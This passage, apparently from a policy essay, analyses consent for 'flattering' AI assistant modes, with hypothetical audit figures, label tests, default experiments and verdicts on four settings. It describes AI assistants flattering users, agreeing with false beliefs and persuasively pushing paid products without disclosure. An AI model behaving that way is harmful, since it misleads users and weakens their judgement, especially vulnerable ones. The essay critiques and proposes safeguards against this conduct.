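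### Labels, samples and a comprehension question

A label based on the invented test above could read, "In our November test, this mode got six more factual answers wrong in every hundred." Unlike the label "Supportive," this gives users a specific drawback to weigh against the pleasure of being praised, and it gives an authority a claim it can ask the provider to prove.

A measured label can quickly go out of date, though. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company made one model's default personality more conversational on 22 January 2026. On 29 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering in ChatGPT for people on the Free and Go plans and those not signed in, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. How much ChatGPT flatters a person by default may now depend on what they pay. A provider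 would have to repeat its test for each model and plan and date the label. Averages can also hide how strongly some people are affected, such as users who are sad when they ask.

Sample answers are easier to grasp. A user who reads an ordinary answer and a flattering one to the same question can see that the flattering answer leaves out the sister's side of the quarrel. But the sample may also work as an advertisement, since most people pick the affirming answer when they see the styles without labels. The provider could reduce this risk by drawing the questions at random from its audit and marking what each answer omits. It shouldn't choose the questions itself, because it could pick ones where the flattery does no harm.

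To test whether the screen works, the provider can ask new users a question before the mode starts: "You've argued with your sister. What might this mode do when you ask who was right?" Suppose there are four possible answers and 62% of people pick the correct one. If everyone who doesn't know guesses evenly, a quarter of them will be right by luck. The share who know, *k*, then satisfies *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.62, so *k* is about 49%. If 85% picked the correct answer with a second label, about 80% would know.

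Faden and Beauchamp would not set a pass mark, and the provider can see that the second label is better without one. The provider could also require people who answer wrongly to read an explanation before the mode starts. This would irritate some of them, and others would click through until they hit the right answer. Passing also doesn't show that a user can resist flattery.

### Swapping the default

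If flattery is off by default, some people who would enjoy it won't get it, but if it is on by default, others will get it without ever having wanted it.

An experiment can show how common each mistake is. Suppose a provider randomly assigns new users to three groups. When the mode is on by default, 66% have it on a month later. When it is off by default, 28% do. The third group has to choose between two plainly worded options, and 40% pick the mode. If this plain choice is the best guide to what people want, then out of every hundred users, the "on" default gives the mode to at least 26 who would not have picked it, and the "off" default leaves at least 12 without it who would have. The 40% is only an estimate, because new users have to choose before they know the assistant.

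Even if the two numbers were reversed, the provider would still have a reason to keep flattery off by default, because only the "on" default exposes people to an influence they never permitted. For tone alone, where permission matters little, the provider can reasonably base the default on the numbers.

The provider should also test different orders and names for the options. If half as many users choose the same mode when it is called "Takes your side" instead of "Supportive", many of those who chose "Supportive" were responding to the name rather than to what the mode does.

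### A week without the mode

After its failed update in April 2025, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement, but flattery may also affect how satisfied people are after six months. A break provides a different kind of evidence.

Suppose 800 randomly chosen users of a provider's flattering mode agree to take part in a test. The provider switches the mode off for 400 of them for a week and leaves it on for the rest. It then asks everyone to answer yes or no to whether they want the mode from now on. Because everyone has to answer, inertia can't explain a difference between the groups. If 88% of those who kept the mode say yes, but only 55% of those who went without it do, the break has changed the answers of about a third of the people who took it.

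The provider can't tell from these figures which answer is better. The mode may have impaired people's judgement, or they may have forgotten how much they liked it. The provider could learn more by showing both groups pairs of their old answers, with and without flattery, and asking again. It should also count anyone who stops using the assistant during the week, since leaving them out would distort the result. A gap of 33 points is large enough that the provider should make the permission expire and ask people to renew it only after a break. A gap of three points would support a longer permission and fewer interruptions.

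### Asking the assistant to stop flattering

People who can't find a setting that reduces flattery often write an instruction, such as "tell me when I'm wrong". Some evidence suggests this can work. In *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (roughly, "Why do chatbots agree with us even when we're wrong?"), Coirault (2026) reports that a team of researchers managed to reduce this tendency to agree. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, written instructions to be warm made models worse at correcting users' mistakes, so other instructions can probably make them better at it.

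Success in an experiment doesn't guarantee that one sentence in a user's settings will work. A commercial assistant also follows hidden instructions from its provider and may remember months of conversation, and either could make it more agreeable again. In TechRadar's test, ChatGPT kept offering comfort after the tester turned down its warmth.

An assistant that disagrees more often isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose someone puts 100 true and 100 false statements to an assistant as their own beliefs. Without an instruction, it accepts 95 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones, which makes 45 mistakes. With "tell me when I'm wrong", it accepts 80 true and 15 false, which cuts the mistakes to 35, although it now disputes 15 more statements that the user had right. A harsher instruction might leave it accepting 55 true and 10 false and making 55 mistakes, more than with no instruction.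 An auditor who counted only false agreement would rank the harsher instruction best.

Instructions are useful, but providers shouldn't rely on them as the way for users to opt out of flattery. A user has to suspect the flattery before they think of writing an instruction against it, and they can't easily check whether it worked.

### Vulnerable users and the legal file

To look for a vulnerable group, the provider can split every result above by what volunteers have told it about bereavement, mood and loneliness. Suppose 62% of all users pass the comprehension question but only 45% of the recently bereaved do. After allowing for guesses, only about 27% of the bereaved understand the mode, so the provider should rewrite the label for everyone. It should also suspend the mode for any user who describes a crisis. Some users will resent losing a sympathetic voice at that moment, and the assistant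 will sometimes wrongly detect a crisis, so the assistant should stay kind and stop only the automatic agreement.

The same records would cover most of what a European authority would ask for. If few users returned after a break, for instance, that would suggest that the mode affects decisions to keep subscribing.

This gives companies a reason not to test, because a provider that never looked for a harmful effect can say it didn't know, while one that measured the effect and left it off the label can hardly claim good faith. A legal duty to test any setting that changes how much an AI agrees with people would remove that advantage, at some cost to small companies.

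### The four verdicts

| Setting | What decides the matter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "More warmth" | Whether accuracy and agreement stay the same | Acceptable if they do; otherwise the provider must treat it as a flattering mode |
| (b) "Always take my side" | Whether users can still judge the mode, and who else it affects | Acceptable for a limited time and purpose; not as a standing mode for every conversation |
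| (c) "Push me to keep to my running plan" | Whether the coach recognises a good reason to stop | Acceptable |
| (d) "Recommend partner products persuasively, in return for a cheaper subscription" | Whether the user can tell advice from sales talk | Unacceptable as worded; marked advertisements in return for a discount are acceptable |

The running coach is the easiest to approve. The user names the goal and gets most of the benefit, and the assistant's nagging is easy to notice. The remaining question is what the coach should do when the runner changes her mind. In a similar example from OpenAI's new Spec, reported by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI thinks the model should neither place the order at once nor refuse flatly, but ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a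 little. A coach could likewise respect both the runner and her plan by asking whether the problem is her knee or the weather.

A defender of consent would go further and let the runner bind herself, for instance by delaying any cancellation until the next day. A critic would answer that her later self also has a say. The revised Spec is closer to the critic's view. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, the model should help people reflect but not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". A one-day delay with an exception for injuries seems a fair compromise.

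"More warmth" passes if the audit shows that only the tone changes. It then needs little consent, and the provider may turn on a mild version by default. If the warmer setting gives more wrong answers or sides with users more often, its name is misleading, and the provider has to fix it or label it as flattery. A defender and a critic can agree on this and still disagree about what passing the audit shows. The critic will point to people who come to want a warm AI more while enjoying it less, which no accuracy test would detect. The defender can reply that plenty of television has the same effect. The best evidence on that point is whether people return after a week away, and it should decide how prominently the provider promotes the setting.

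The partner-products setting fails at the step where the user waives a norm, in this case the expectation that an adviser isn't secretly working for the seller. A user can accept advertising in general, but while reading a recommendation for running shoes they can't tell whether the assistant would have made it without the payment. The provider can fix this by labelling each paid recommendation when it appears. It should also keep paid products out of answers about health and debt, and avoid using what the user has confided to sell to them. OpenAI's October 2025 rules set a related limit for ChatGPT itself, where people expect objectivity. OpenAI did not want third-party customisation to introduce biases or omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

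The discount can still leave a subscriber worse off. Suppose it is worth €96 a year, and that the things people buy because of the sales talk are worth half their price to them. A subscriber who spends an extra €192 a year loses the whole discount, and anyone who spends more would have been better off paying full price. The provider could measure the extra spending by leaving paid recommendations out for a random group of subscribers. A defender would publish the figure and let people decide. A critic would object that a discount appeals most to people who are short of money, who can least afford the extra purchases. Marking advertisements largely satisfies the defender, but it meets the critic's objection only if the full-price plan stays affordable, which the settings screen can't ensure.

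The two disagree most about "Always take my side". The best version is off by default and has a label that most users have been shown to understand. The user turns it on for one purpose, such as getting through a first draft or preparing for a hard conversation, and it expires. It never makes factual answers less accurate, and it stops when the user asks for a straight answer or describes a crisis. A novelist who uses it this way has authorised what she gets, and the provider does not wrong her.

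A version that stays on in every conversation is different. It would affect answers about chest pain and mortgages as well as poems, all because of a choice made months earlier, and the user's ability to assess it may have changed since then. Defenders can say that users may switch it off at any time. If nine in ten users wanted it back after a real break, and could say what it leaves out, critics would have to drop most of their argument about damaged judgement. If only three in ten did, defenders could no longer treat continued use as consent. No provider has published such a figure, and until one does, the company that profits from the mode should bear the burden of proof.

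Even a figure of nine in ten would not resolve the concern about the sister. The revised Spec requires "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow, according to 日本時事新聞, but it places this rule at the user level. If the rule covers advice as well as actions, the permission would presumably come from the brother who is angry with her. A defender will accept that, because friends often take sides in private. A critic will say that a friend does this once, for someone they know, while a company would do it for every customer who has quarrelled with somebody. The most a provider can do for the sister is ensure that the mode never invents facts about her and mentions her likely side of the story when the user is about to act on the advice.
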